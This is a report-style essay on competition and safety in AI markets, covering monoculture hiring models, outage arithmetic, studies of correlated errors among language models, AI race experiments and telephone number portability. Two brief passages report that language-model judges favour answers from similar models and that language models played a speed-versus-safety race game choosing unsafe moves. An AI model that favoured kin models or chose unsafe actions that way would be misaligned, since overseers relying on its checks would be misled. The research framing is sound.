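In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would have an independent ranking,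 which might identify a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

Their main theorem needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if they both used human evaluators.

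To see why, suppose an algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well by adopting it or by keeping its human evaluator. If both firms adopt it, each does as well as a firm that kept its human evaluator while its rival used the algorithm. That is worse than each would do if both kept human evaluators. Each firm ignores the harm that its better choices do to the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

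The losses in their examples are modest. In one example with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. In another with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss disappears when the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, and under some patterns of error, sharing a ranking does no harm or even helps.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve, for any number of firms and sources. The proof considers the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. If other firms ahead of them in line already hire people worth at least half of that total, the result follows. Otherwise, people worth at least half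 are still available, and firms could hire them by switching to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

The guarantee assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how badly sources can violate the second assumption, there is no limit on the losses. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring about systematic biases, which a shared AI model can have, than about ordinary errors. For example, if every company reviewed its software with a model that tended to rate a certain kind of insecure code as safe, they would all miss the same flaw.

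### One provider or four

A simple calculation makes the danger from shared shocks easier to see. Suppose one AI provider serves everyone and is down in 1 percent of weeks. If four providers of equal size replaced it, each also down in 1 percent of weeks and failing independently, an average of 1 percent of users would still lose service each week.

But splitting the market replaces rare total outages with more frequent partial ones. With one provider, everyone is down in 1 percent of weeks. With four, everyone is down in 0.01⁴ of weeks, or one in 100 million, and at least one provider is down in 1 − 0.99⁴ of weeks, or 3.9 percent.

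Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the share of users affected. A hospital whose system fails might send patients elsewhere, but it can't if every hospital has lost the same system. Insurers face a similar problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one large loss but can't easily price simultaneous losses from an AI provider's failure.

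If harm grows with the square of the market share affected, expected harm for independent providers is p² + p(1 − p)H, where p is each provider's chance of failure and H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index divided by 10,000. When p is 1 percent per week, expected weekly harm is 0.01 for a single provider (H = 1) and 0.002575 for four equal providers (H = 0.25). To match the four, the single provider would have to fail in about 0.26 percent of weeks, or roughly once every seven and a half years instead of once every two.

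On this assumption, expected harm rises linearly with the standard measure of concentration. Moving from one provider to two removes about half the harm, while moving from three to four removes only another 8 percent of the original amount. Adding a second provider therefore improves resilience the most, but in the contest model of racing, the second firm also added the most danger.

A monopolist might be able to spend enough on backup systems to become four times as reliable. But if harm grew with the cube of the share affected, the monopolist would have to fail in under about 0.07 percent of weeks to be safer than four providers. If harm were proportional to the share, one provider and four would be equally good.

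Some harms, such as the theft of a model that can help build biological weapons, are about as bad however small the developer's market share. If four developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of such a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 3.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single developer. The calculation is therefore a reason to spread users across providers to limit outages, but also to avoid increasing the number of places from which a dangerous model could leak.

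### Four providers on one cloud

This calculation assumes that providers fail independently. In practice they may not, because they depend on infrastructure that *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out is even more concentrated than the model market.

Suppose all four providers run on one cloud that is down in 0.8 percent of weeks. Each provider's own failures bring its total to 1 percent of weeks, as before.

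| Arrangement | Average share of users down | Chance everyone is down | Chance someone is down | Expected harm (one provider = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Four independent providers | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% | 26 |
| Four providers on one cloud | 1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 85 |

Sharing a cloud removes about 80 percent of the gain from having four providers, because the cloud causes about 80 percent of each provider's outages. If it caused half of them, about half the gain would disappear. Adding more providers barely helps, since even a hundred equal providers on the same cloud would lower expected harm only from 85 to 80. Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derives a similar floor on risk for AI agents built on a common model, where one fault can affect every agent at once.

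Models can fail together even without sharing a cloud provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. If so, the number of providers overstates their diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using simulated financial markets, where adding providers did not address the main cause of correlated failures. Experiments have begun to measure how much different models' errors overlap.

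Independent providers help much more if customers can move between them during an outage. A customer with one independent backup loses service only when both providers fail, which cuts outages from 1 percent of weeks to 0.01 percent. If both providers run on the shared cloud, outages fall only to about 0.8 percent of weeks. Switching between independent providers reduces the average outage as well as the chance of a total one, so lock-in reduces resilience as well as accountability. But the other providers need spare capacity, because when one of four equal providers fails, its users add a third to the load on each of the others.

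*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that most application developers already keep backups with other providers. These work well for outages, which customers notice immediately. But a model that keeps running and gives subtly wrong answers may not trigger a switch to the backup.

Customers could instead spread their routine work across several models, so that a hidden fault in one affects only part of it. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* examines how diversification can make each fund safer but also make funds' portfolios more alike, which can increase the risk to the financial system as a whole. Similarly, if every bank divided its work among the same four models, each would lose less from a fault in one of them, but all the banks would suffer the loss at the same time.

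## Experiments on defaults, switching and shared errors

The formal models make testable assumptions about behavior. Some assume that customers leave once a supplier's faults cost them more than switching would. Others assume that different suppliers fail independently, or that developers hurry more when they have more rivals. The most relevant experiments mostly took place outside the AI market, and they support some of these assumptions better than others.

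### Why people stay with Google

Google has about 90 percent of the world market for web search, though its users can switch for free in a few clicks. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why they stay, using a field experiment. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited 2,354 Americans, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop. The final sample is the 1,461 people who kept it installed for two months. Before the experiment, 96 percent of participants did most of their searches on Google.

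The researchers assigned the Google users at random to one of four groups:

- The control group (52 people) only learned how to change their bookmarks.
- The active choice group (149) had to name the search engine they wanted as their default and got help setting it.
- The switch bonus group (1,059) could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same active choice.
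- The default change group (136) could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then received no further instructions.

In the active choice group, only 1.2 percent moved to Bing. Of the people offered $10 to try Bing, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those kept it when they had to choose again without payment. About 19 percent of everyone who received the offer therefore kept Bing. Among those who kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users apparently stayed with Google because they underestimated a rival they had little experience of, which weakens the 1.2 percent figure as evidence that people simply prefer Google.

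In the default change group, 81 percent accepted the $10, and 60 percent of those were still using Bing after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. When the researchers asked why they had stayed, 38 percent said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. About half of the whole group was on Bing after two weeks, compared with 19 percent of the $10 group once its members had to choose. Inattention probably explains most of that gap, since the default change group was paid to use Bing for only two days.

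Allcott and colleagues then fitted a demand model to these results. They estimated that switching costs are near zero but that 34 percent of users never reconsider their search engine. Without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent. So most of Google's lead reflects real preference, though often a mild one. The median Chrome user would need to be paid only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks.

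The most relevant result for safety may come from a smaller test within the $10 group. For about half of these people, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results, so the least relevant links on each page came first. They rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate is consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of 9 points. If customers react so weakly to a fault they can see on every page, a supplier that quietly cuts its safety testing would probably lose few of them. Low switching costs are therefore not enough to make a supplier accountable, because customers also have to notice the problem and know that the alternative is decent.

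In the same model, the remedies that substantially change market shares are the ones that get people to try Bing. A screen that asks new Chrome users to choose a search engine, as EU rules require, would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year because many strongly prefer Google. Starting everyone on Bing and showing the choice screen later would cut Google's share by 15 points with almost no net loss to users. Giving Bing access to Google's search data would have little effect, although Allcott and colleagues consider that estimate more speculative.

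Search differs greatly from enterprise AI. A company that has built its software around one model has switching costs that this experiment could not measure. It may also have staff who compare suppliers, so inattention could matter less. The closest parallel is probably an AI assistant that comes with a phone or an office suite, without the user choosing it. The participants were also paid survey takers who were younger and better educated than American adults in general.

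### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Having several suppliers protects users from bad answers only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree mostly when both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, this happened 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

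More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies about 60 percent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Agreement rises to about 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, but coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, higher accuracy adds about 5 points and a shared company adds about 7. Sharing a developer makes models more alike, but using different developers does not come close to removing the overlap on either leaderboard.

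Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Using different models therefore avoided most of the exclusion caused by a single model, but left far more than independent rankings would. Some of the remaining exclusion may be justified, since some applicants were a poor fit.

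Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 81.3 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they are identical. The full version of κ uses the probability a model gives to every option instead of just its top answer.

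Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. They also found that models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). Developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a rival's model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes.

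The models in those two studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the average correlation is ρ, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The three companies' models therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Three of Google's Gemini models provided slightly more, at 1.6.

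One mundane explanation for the shared errors is that some of the answer keys are wrong, so good models are marked wrong on the same questions when they answer correctly. Suppose 4 percent of the keys are wrong and each judge independently errs 4 percent of the time. Each judge would appear to be 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even though their true errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the keys barely changed the correlation among weaker open-weight judges, but they matter much more for models that rarely err. Wrong keys could also partly explain the older finding that errors become more alike as models improve.

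Tests on computer code depend less on answer keys, because researchers can run a program and see whether it works. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 95 percent. Using different models helped, since voting captured less than 30 percent of the possible gain when all the programs came from the same model. Knight and Leveson found in a classic experiment that programs written by separate human teams also tended to fail on the same inputs.

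Most other recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, however, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

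*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an exception. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a group of weaker models correlated at about 0.90. The set of tasks is small, but the result shows that strong models don't always share weaknesses.

Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer, which makes agreement look more meaningful than it is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the excess agreement was much smaller after this correction but still positive, averaging between 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance. Some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model. Pairs whose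 answers to open-ended prompts differed more in meaning were no less likely to fail together, so a customer can't choose a good backup just by checking whether its answers seem different.

In the previous section's formula for expected harm, these correlations change the concentration term H to 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ for n equal providers. Three equal providers have an HHI of 3,333, but with a correlation of 0.56, their shared errors would be as harmful as those of a market with an HHI of about 7,100. Even if wrong answer keys accounted for half of that correlation, the figure would be 5,200. On this evidence, splitting a frontier developer into two similar ones would add little protection against wrong answers.

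Adding a different kind of model might help more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. The correlation is low partly because the errors of a model that is rarely wrong can't correlate strongly with those of a model that is often wrong. The weaker open-weight models' own mistakes also limit their value. On the 400 general comparisons, a vote among the GPT, Claude and Grok models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of frontier and open-weight models. On 300 comparisons from a dataset built for safety training, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent right compared with 68 percent.

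These studies are mainly relevant to the risk that many users will rely on the same wrong answer while every service appears to be working. None of them measured outages, which depend more on shared infrastructure than on how similar the models are, and errors on multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to shared security flaws.

### Races in the laboratory

There appears to be no good experiment in which people trade speed against safety while the number of rivals varies. The nearest human study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used two players in every race. In each round, players choose Safe, which moves them one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps and earns more. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end wins 100 points but may lose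 everything. The chance of losing everything is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

The data from 338 participants did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and neither did a player's general appetite for risk. The findings about rivalry came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one version of the analysis.

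The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but were estimated to be more likely to choose it if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Also, only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback, so the game leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to most of the formal models.

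*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the same game to as many as five players, using seven language models instead of people. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as groups grew from three to five players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could repeat the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoff, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change their choices. Pham and colleagues call the results exploratory and do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

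The experiment's design would make that effect hard to isolate anyway, because all players share a fixed benefit in each round. If everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 1 point in a group of two but loses 0.2 points in a group of five. Players in larger groups therefore face more rivals and earn less, and either could change their behavior.

Other evidence is more indirect. Earlier experiments on contests, which *Falling Behind* reviews, found that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning. Extra rivals lower each player's chance, so this finding fits the view that a crowded race is more dangerous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, but its lessons come from interviews with three people who ran the game rather than a controlled comparison. A cleaner test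 would put two to five human players in the same race, keep the payoffs per player constant and make a disaster harm all of them.

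## What telephone number portability did to competition

Since the 1990s, many governments have required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they change network. Customers had previously lost their numbers when they left, so these number portability rules made switching easier across a whole market at once. Economists have compared prices and market shares before and after the rules took effect. They did not measure safety, so their results are relevant to AI safety only through suppliers' accountability to their customers. A supplier that cuts its prices because customers can leave may also have to take more care over what it sells them.

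### How a number changes networks

Phone companies originally received numbers in blocks, so the digits showed which network served a customer. Once customers can keep their numbers when they switch, networks need another way to route calls, usually a shared database that lists which network now serves each number. Every network has to cooperate, including the one losing the customer.

In the EU, the new network leads the process of moving a number, and customers usually deal only with that network, according to BEREC (2026), which brings together Europe's telecom regulators. The new network checks their identity, gets their explicit consent and contacts the old network. The networks then have one working day from the agreed date to move the number, and the old contract normally ends automatically.

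According to *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)* (Olivo, Flores and Bañez, 2025), a customer in the Philippines has to start with the old network, which checks that the customer owes it nothing and has not moved the number in the last 60 days, then issues a nine-digit code. The customer has 15 days to take the code to the new network, which arranges for the number to be moved within 48 hours.

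The old network has little reason to do its part well, since it bears the cost of handling the request and loses the customer's payments. Because it issues the code, it also learns which customers are about to leave and can make them a last offer, although Philippine law forbids networks to persuade customers to delay or cancel. But the old network already knows the customer, so its check can make it harder for a stranger to take the number.

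Losing a number was a problem mainly because other people knew it. Mobile customers had to tell all their contacts and risked missing calls from anyone who hadn't heard. Businesses had printed their numbers on advertisements, stationery and business cards. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons 2009) reviews two South Korean studies of how much keeping a number mattered. In one, mobile users were willing to pay an average of 3.24 percent of their monthly bill for the option of keeping their number. The other estimated that portability cut average switching costs by more than 35 percent, which suggests that much of the cost of switching was unrelated to the number.

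### What happened to prices

The cleanest evidence comes from American toll-free numbers, where the business pays for its customers' calls. Until May 1993, the three digits after 800 identified the phone company, so a business that left AT&T for its rival MCI lost its number. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* examines 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses from 1990 to 1994. Some included toll-free calls. The others served as a comparison group because they covered only services that a business could always switch to another company without losing a number.

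Average prices fell by 4.4 percent after portability. Toll-free calls made up 31 percent of the average contract, so Viard estimates that toll-free prices fell by about 14 percent. Prices in the comparison group did not change significantly. A separate analysis of stand-alone toll-free services from AT&T and MCI found a similar fall.

Part of the fall in prices came before any business could move its number. In contracts that included toll-free calls, prices dropped by 3.4 percent after the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, decided in August 1991 to introduce the technology for portability. They dropped another 4.4 percent once portability took effect. Businesses that signed contracts between the decision and the start of portability knew they would soon be able to switch carriers and keep their numbers. The threat of losing customers can therefore discipline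 a supplier before many of them leave.

The result also helps answer whether lock-in raises prices overall, which theory alone doesn't settle. American rules required phone companies to charge old and new customers the same price, so AT&T couldn't offer new customers a discount while charging locked-in customers more. Easier switching could have raised that single price, because a company has less reason to compete for new customers if it can't keep them. This effect should be strongest in a growing market, and toll-free calling grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999. Prices fell anyway, which implies that AT&T had gained more from charging locked-in customers than it had given up to attract new ones.

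Large customers benefited most. Viard found that each doubling in the size of a contract added 2.4 percentage points to the fall in its price. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found a similar pattern among American mobile plans after portability arrived there in November 2003:

| Type of plan | Fall in monthly price | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest minutes | $0.19 | 0.97% |
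| Medium volume | $3.64 | 4.84% |
| High volume | $10.29 | 6.81% |

If AI markets worked the same way, large companies would gain more than people with a basic chatbot subscription.

Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, studied the same American rule using advertised prices from January 2003 to June 2004. They estimated that prices fell by 5.4 percent on average, but by only 2.1 percent when they left out the first two months and the last. All the cities in their data adopted portability at the same time, which left no unaffected market for comparison, so their estimate is much weaker evidence than Viard's that portability lowered prices.

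*The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) uses data on 47 mobile companies in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. It estimates that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15 percent and was worth at least €2.15 per person every quarter, or €880 million across the 15 countries. That was about 15 percent of the total increase in consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, so most of the increase had other causes.

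In theory, portability can also raise some prices. Callers could once tell from a mobile number which network they were calling and what the call would cost. Buehler and Haucap argue that portability obscures this, so a network can charge more for calls from other networks. They conclude that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. The evidence on average prices suggests that any such increases did not outweigh the benefits of competition, at least where moving a number was quick.

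### Lower prices without smaller leaders

Number portability can lower prices and still help the largest network grow. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, attribute this to the common practice of charging less for calls within a network than for calls to another network.

Suppose calls cost 5 cents a minute within a network and 10 cents between networks, and one network has 60 percent of customers while its rival has 40 percent. Someone who makes 200 minutes of calls a month, spread evenly across all customers, pays $14 on the larger network and $16 on the smaller one. If changing network means losing a number worth $50 to them, a customer of the smaller network may not bother to move to save $2 a month. With portability, more customers will move, and each move widens the gap between the two bills. Once the split is 70 to 30, the bills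 are $13 and $17. Both networks may have to cut their prices to keep customers who can now leave, but the smaller one starts at a disadvantage.

Shi and colleagues support this argument with evidence from Hong Kong, which adopted portability in March 1999. They conclude that the policy, which its supporters had hoped would help small networks grow, may instead have sped up concentration.

Results in other countries were more mixed. In the Philippines, DITO, a newcomer to a market that Smart and Globe had long shared, attracted many switching customers in the first ten months of portability, but its gains then declined. By the end of 2024, Smart had received 67 percent of all numbers moved, Globe 18 percent and DITO about 15 percent. In South Korea, customers moved 584,205 numbers in May 2026. All three large networks gained more customers than they lost, according to Asia Business Daily's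 *584,205 Mobile Number Portability Cases in May*, so smaller operators must have lost customers overall.

In the United States, service quality seems to have mattered more than size. Chen and colleagues compared Verizon, which had the best ratings for call quality and customer satisfaction, with AT&T, which had the worst. Both cut prices by nearly the same amount (5.6 and 5.7 percent), but Verizon's average market share then rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2, from 19.5 to 15.2 percent. AT&T might have lost some of these customers anyway. Still, the result suggests that customers who are free to leave will punish poor quality as well as high prices, which makes it the closest result in these studies to accountability for safety.

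It is less clear whether large companies respond more strongly than small ones. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple regression. They then tried to remove other influences on market share by using the territories that American phone companies inherited from the 1984 breakup of the Bell telephone monopoly. With this correction, a company with a fairly large share cut its prices by 6.4 percent more than one with a fairly small share. In preliminary work on 52 countries, Keller, Miller and Wei found that companies priced less aggressively after portability when they faced large competitors.

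In Lyons's study of mobile prices in 30 countries, none of the three measures of concentration had a significant effect. The average HHI in these markets was 3,770, more than double the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. This is some evidence that customers in a concentrated market can still get better terms if they can easily leave. But the analysis relied on changes within each country, and market shares usually change slowly, so it could easily have missed an effect of concentration.

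When a market has few suppliers, they can also more easily agree not to compete for each other's customers. In March 2025, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the country's three main mobile companies a provisional 114 billion won ($78.5 million). It found that they had coordinated for seven years to even out how many customers each gained or lost through number portability, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Imposes 114 Billion KRW Fine*. Lokmat Times (2025) adds that they allegedly checked each company's net gain or loss every day. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) puts the total fine at 96.3 billion won. The companies deny collusion and say they were only complying with the telecom regulator's enforcement of the law, Asia Business Daily reported.

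Olivo and colleagues write that transfers in Korea fell from 3,000 a day in 2014 to 200 in 2016. These are probably net gains and losses, since total transfers in May 2026 averaged almost 19,000 a day. If so, customers kept moving under the alleged agreement, but it kept any one company from gaining much at the others' expense, which removed most of the reward for offering a better deal. Formal models of AI races suggest that rivals can restrain themselves more easily when they can see each other's choices. In Korea, daily figures on each company's gains and losses would have made it easier to restrain competition.

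### Speed, fees and awareness

The effect of portability on prices depended on how quickly a number had to be moved. Lyons studied 30 countries from 1999 to 2006, measuring price as networks' average revenue per minute of calls. Countries that had not yet introduced portability served as a comparison group. In countries that required numbers to be moved within five days, prices fell by about 8 to 9 percent within roughly a year and by 12 to 15 percent in the long run. Where the limit was longer, as in Portugal (20 days) and France (30 days), there was no significant effect.

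Lyons chose the five-day threshold because it divided the data into two groups of similar size, and used official limits because most countries did not publish actual porting times. The analysis also could not account for fees. If countries with slow porting also charged more for it, some of the apparent benefit of speed may come from low fees.

British data suggest that faster number transfers led more customers to keep their old numbers. In the first two years of portability, moving a number took 25 days on average, and only 12 percent of households that changed network kept theirs. When the average fell to five days, the share rose to about 18 percent. Among businesses, it rose from about half to 80 percent.

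Modest fees seem to matter less. A comparison of six countries, which Lyons also reviews, found that fees below about 20 percent of the average monthly bill did little to deter customers, and that free porting was no more popular than cheap porting.

None of these price studies isolates the effect of who starts the porting process. In the Philippines, customers must first get a code from their old network, but that requirement alone probably doesn't explain why so few use porting. Only 71,704 customers used it between September 2021 and December 2024, less than 0.05 percent of registered numbers, even though it is free and 88 percent of moves met the 48-hour limit. India also requires a code from the old network, and the company that handles porting in the Philippines told Olivo and colleagues that about 5 percent of subscribers in the United States and India use porting.

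Lack of awareness is a more likely explanation. In a survey of 452 Filipino mobile users, 80 percent were not at all familiar with the portability law. Of those, 31 percent said they would have been likely to switch if they had known about it, though people often overstate such intentions. Others did not want to switch, and 19 percent of respondents already used two SIM cards, a form of multi-homing that gives access to two networks without moving a number. As in the search engine experiment, low switching costs had little effect on people who never considered switching.

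Even when customers can keep their number, the other services in their bundle may still lock them in. BEREC reports that Italians who move one service out of a bundle often lose their discounts, while Portuguese customers may have to pay off the remaining installments on a device all at once. In Ireland, a significant share of consumers have put off changing broadband provider because their bundles made it complicated.

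### Stolen numbers

Portability also gave criminals a new way to steal phone numbers. In port-out fraud, a criminal pretends to be the victim and asks another network to take over the victim's number. Many banks, email providers and cryptocurrency exchanges send login codes by text message, so the criminal can use the number to reset passwords and empty accounts. In a related fraud, SIM swapping, the criminal persuades the victim's own network to assign the number to a new SIM card.

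The FBI received 1,611 complaints about SIM swapping in 2021, with reported losses of more than $68 million. A SIM swap doesn't require portability, so these figures show how valuable control of a number is to criminals but don't measure the losses portability caused.

In November 2023, the FCC adopted rules against both kinds of fraud. The rules required mobile companies to use secure methods to verify customers before moving a number to another SIM card or network. Companies also had to notify customers immediately of any such request and offer them a free lock that blocks transfers.

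European countries use various safeguards to stop people from moving a phone number without permission. According to BEREC, French customers need a code from their old network, and in Spain an independent company has to confirm requests made by phone. Estonia and Finland use national electronic identity systems. If someone moves a number without permission anyway, roughly half of the regulators that BEREC surveyed have a formal procedure for returning it. The others rely on complaints or on cooperation between the networks.

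Security checks can slow the quick transfers that made portability effective, but they don't have to take days. American transfers typically took two or three hours even in 2003, and an electronic identity check can be almost instant. It is harder to make the check strong enough to stop criminals without giving the old supplier an excuse to obstruct customers who want to leave. In some European countries, networks can still refuse transfers on vague grounds such as "technical problems".

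### A phone number and an AI deployment

A phone number is a single identifier in a standard format that works the same way on every network, but a company's AI deployment has several parts, most of which don't work the same way with another supplier's model.

| Part | What the customer can take | What the customer may have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Rewriting and testing, since models respond differently to the same instructions |
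| Fine-tuned model | The training examples, and the model itself if the supplier releases its parameters | Fine-tuning the new supplier's model |
| Stored history | Any conversations and files the supplier lets it export | Converting them into a form the new system can use |
| Tool connections | Its own software and any connections that follow a shared standard | Permissions, passwords and security checks |

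An AI portability rule might therefore remove a smaller share of switching costs than number portability did. In the earlier example, a supplier's weaker testing cost a customer $200,000, but the customer stayed because switching would have cost $300,000. A 35 percent reduction, as in South Korea, would lower the switching cost to $195,000, just enough to make leaving worthwhile. If a rule covered only prompts and stored history and cut the switching cost by 10 percent, switching would still cost $270,000 and the customer would stay.

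Some of the remaining work of switching is also worth doing. A phone customer doesn't have to worry that their number will behave differently on a new network, but a hospital that changes AI models should test the new one before relying on it. A deadline like the EU's one working day would make sense for handing over a customer's data, but it would be dangerous if it pushed customers to start using a new model before testing it.

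AI deployments are easier to move than phone numbers in one respect. Only one network can serve a phone number at a time, but an AI customer can copy its prompts and data and use two suppliers side by side. It can test the new supplier before leaving the old one, and perhaps keep the old one as a backup. However, copying can also make fraud harder to detect. If an impostor exports a company's AI data, the company still has the original and may notice nothing, whereas a victim of port-out fraud soon notices that their phone has stopped working.

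Portability could also benefit large AI suppliers, as it did large phone networks. Cheap calls within a network made the biggest network more attractive to customers who were free to switch. A company that sells both AI models and office software could gain a similar advantage by making its model work best with its own products. Customers could then move their data to any supplier and still mostly choose the same few.

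The analogy is weakest for safety, because cutbacks in an AI developer's safety testing are much harder for customers to see than a higher phone bill or a dropped call. When switching carriers became easier, prices and call reliability improved, or customers moved to get better ones. Portability would do little about cutbacks in safety testing unless customers had independent test results or their own test cases to run on each supplier's model.

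## Competition and safety in other inspected industries

The studies of phone companies measured prices, which customers can read on a bill. In a few other industries, researchers have measured how safety or accuracy changed with the number of competitors. Competition made some of these industries safer and others less safe.

### Emissions tests

Many governments require regular tests of cars' exhaust systems and license private garages to carry them out. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that 27 American states use competing private firms, 11 use state-run facilities and one uses a licensed private monopoly. Where garages compete, the driver chooses and pays the tester, and usually wants a pass more than an accurate result.

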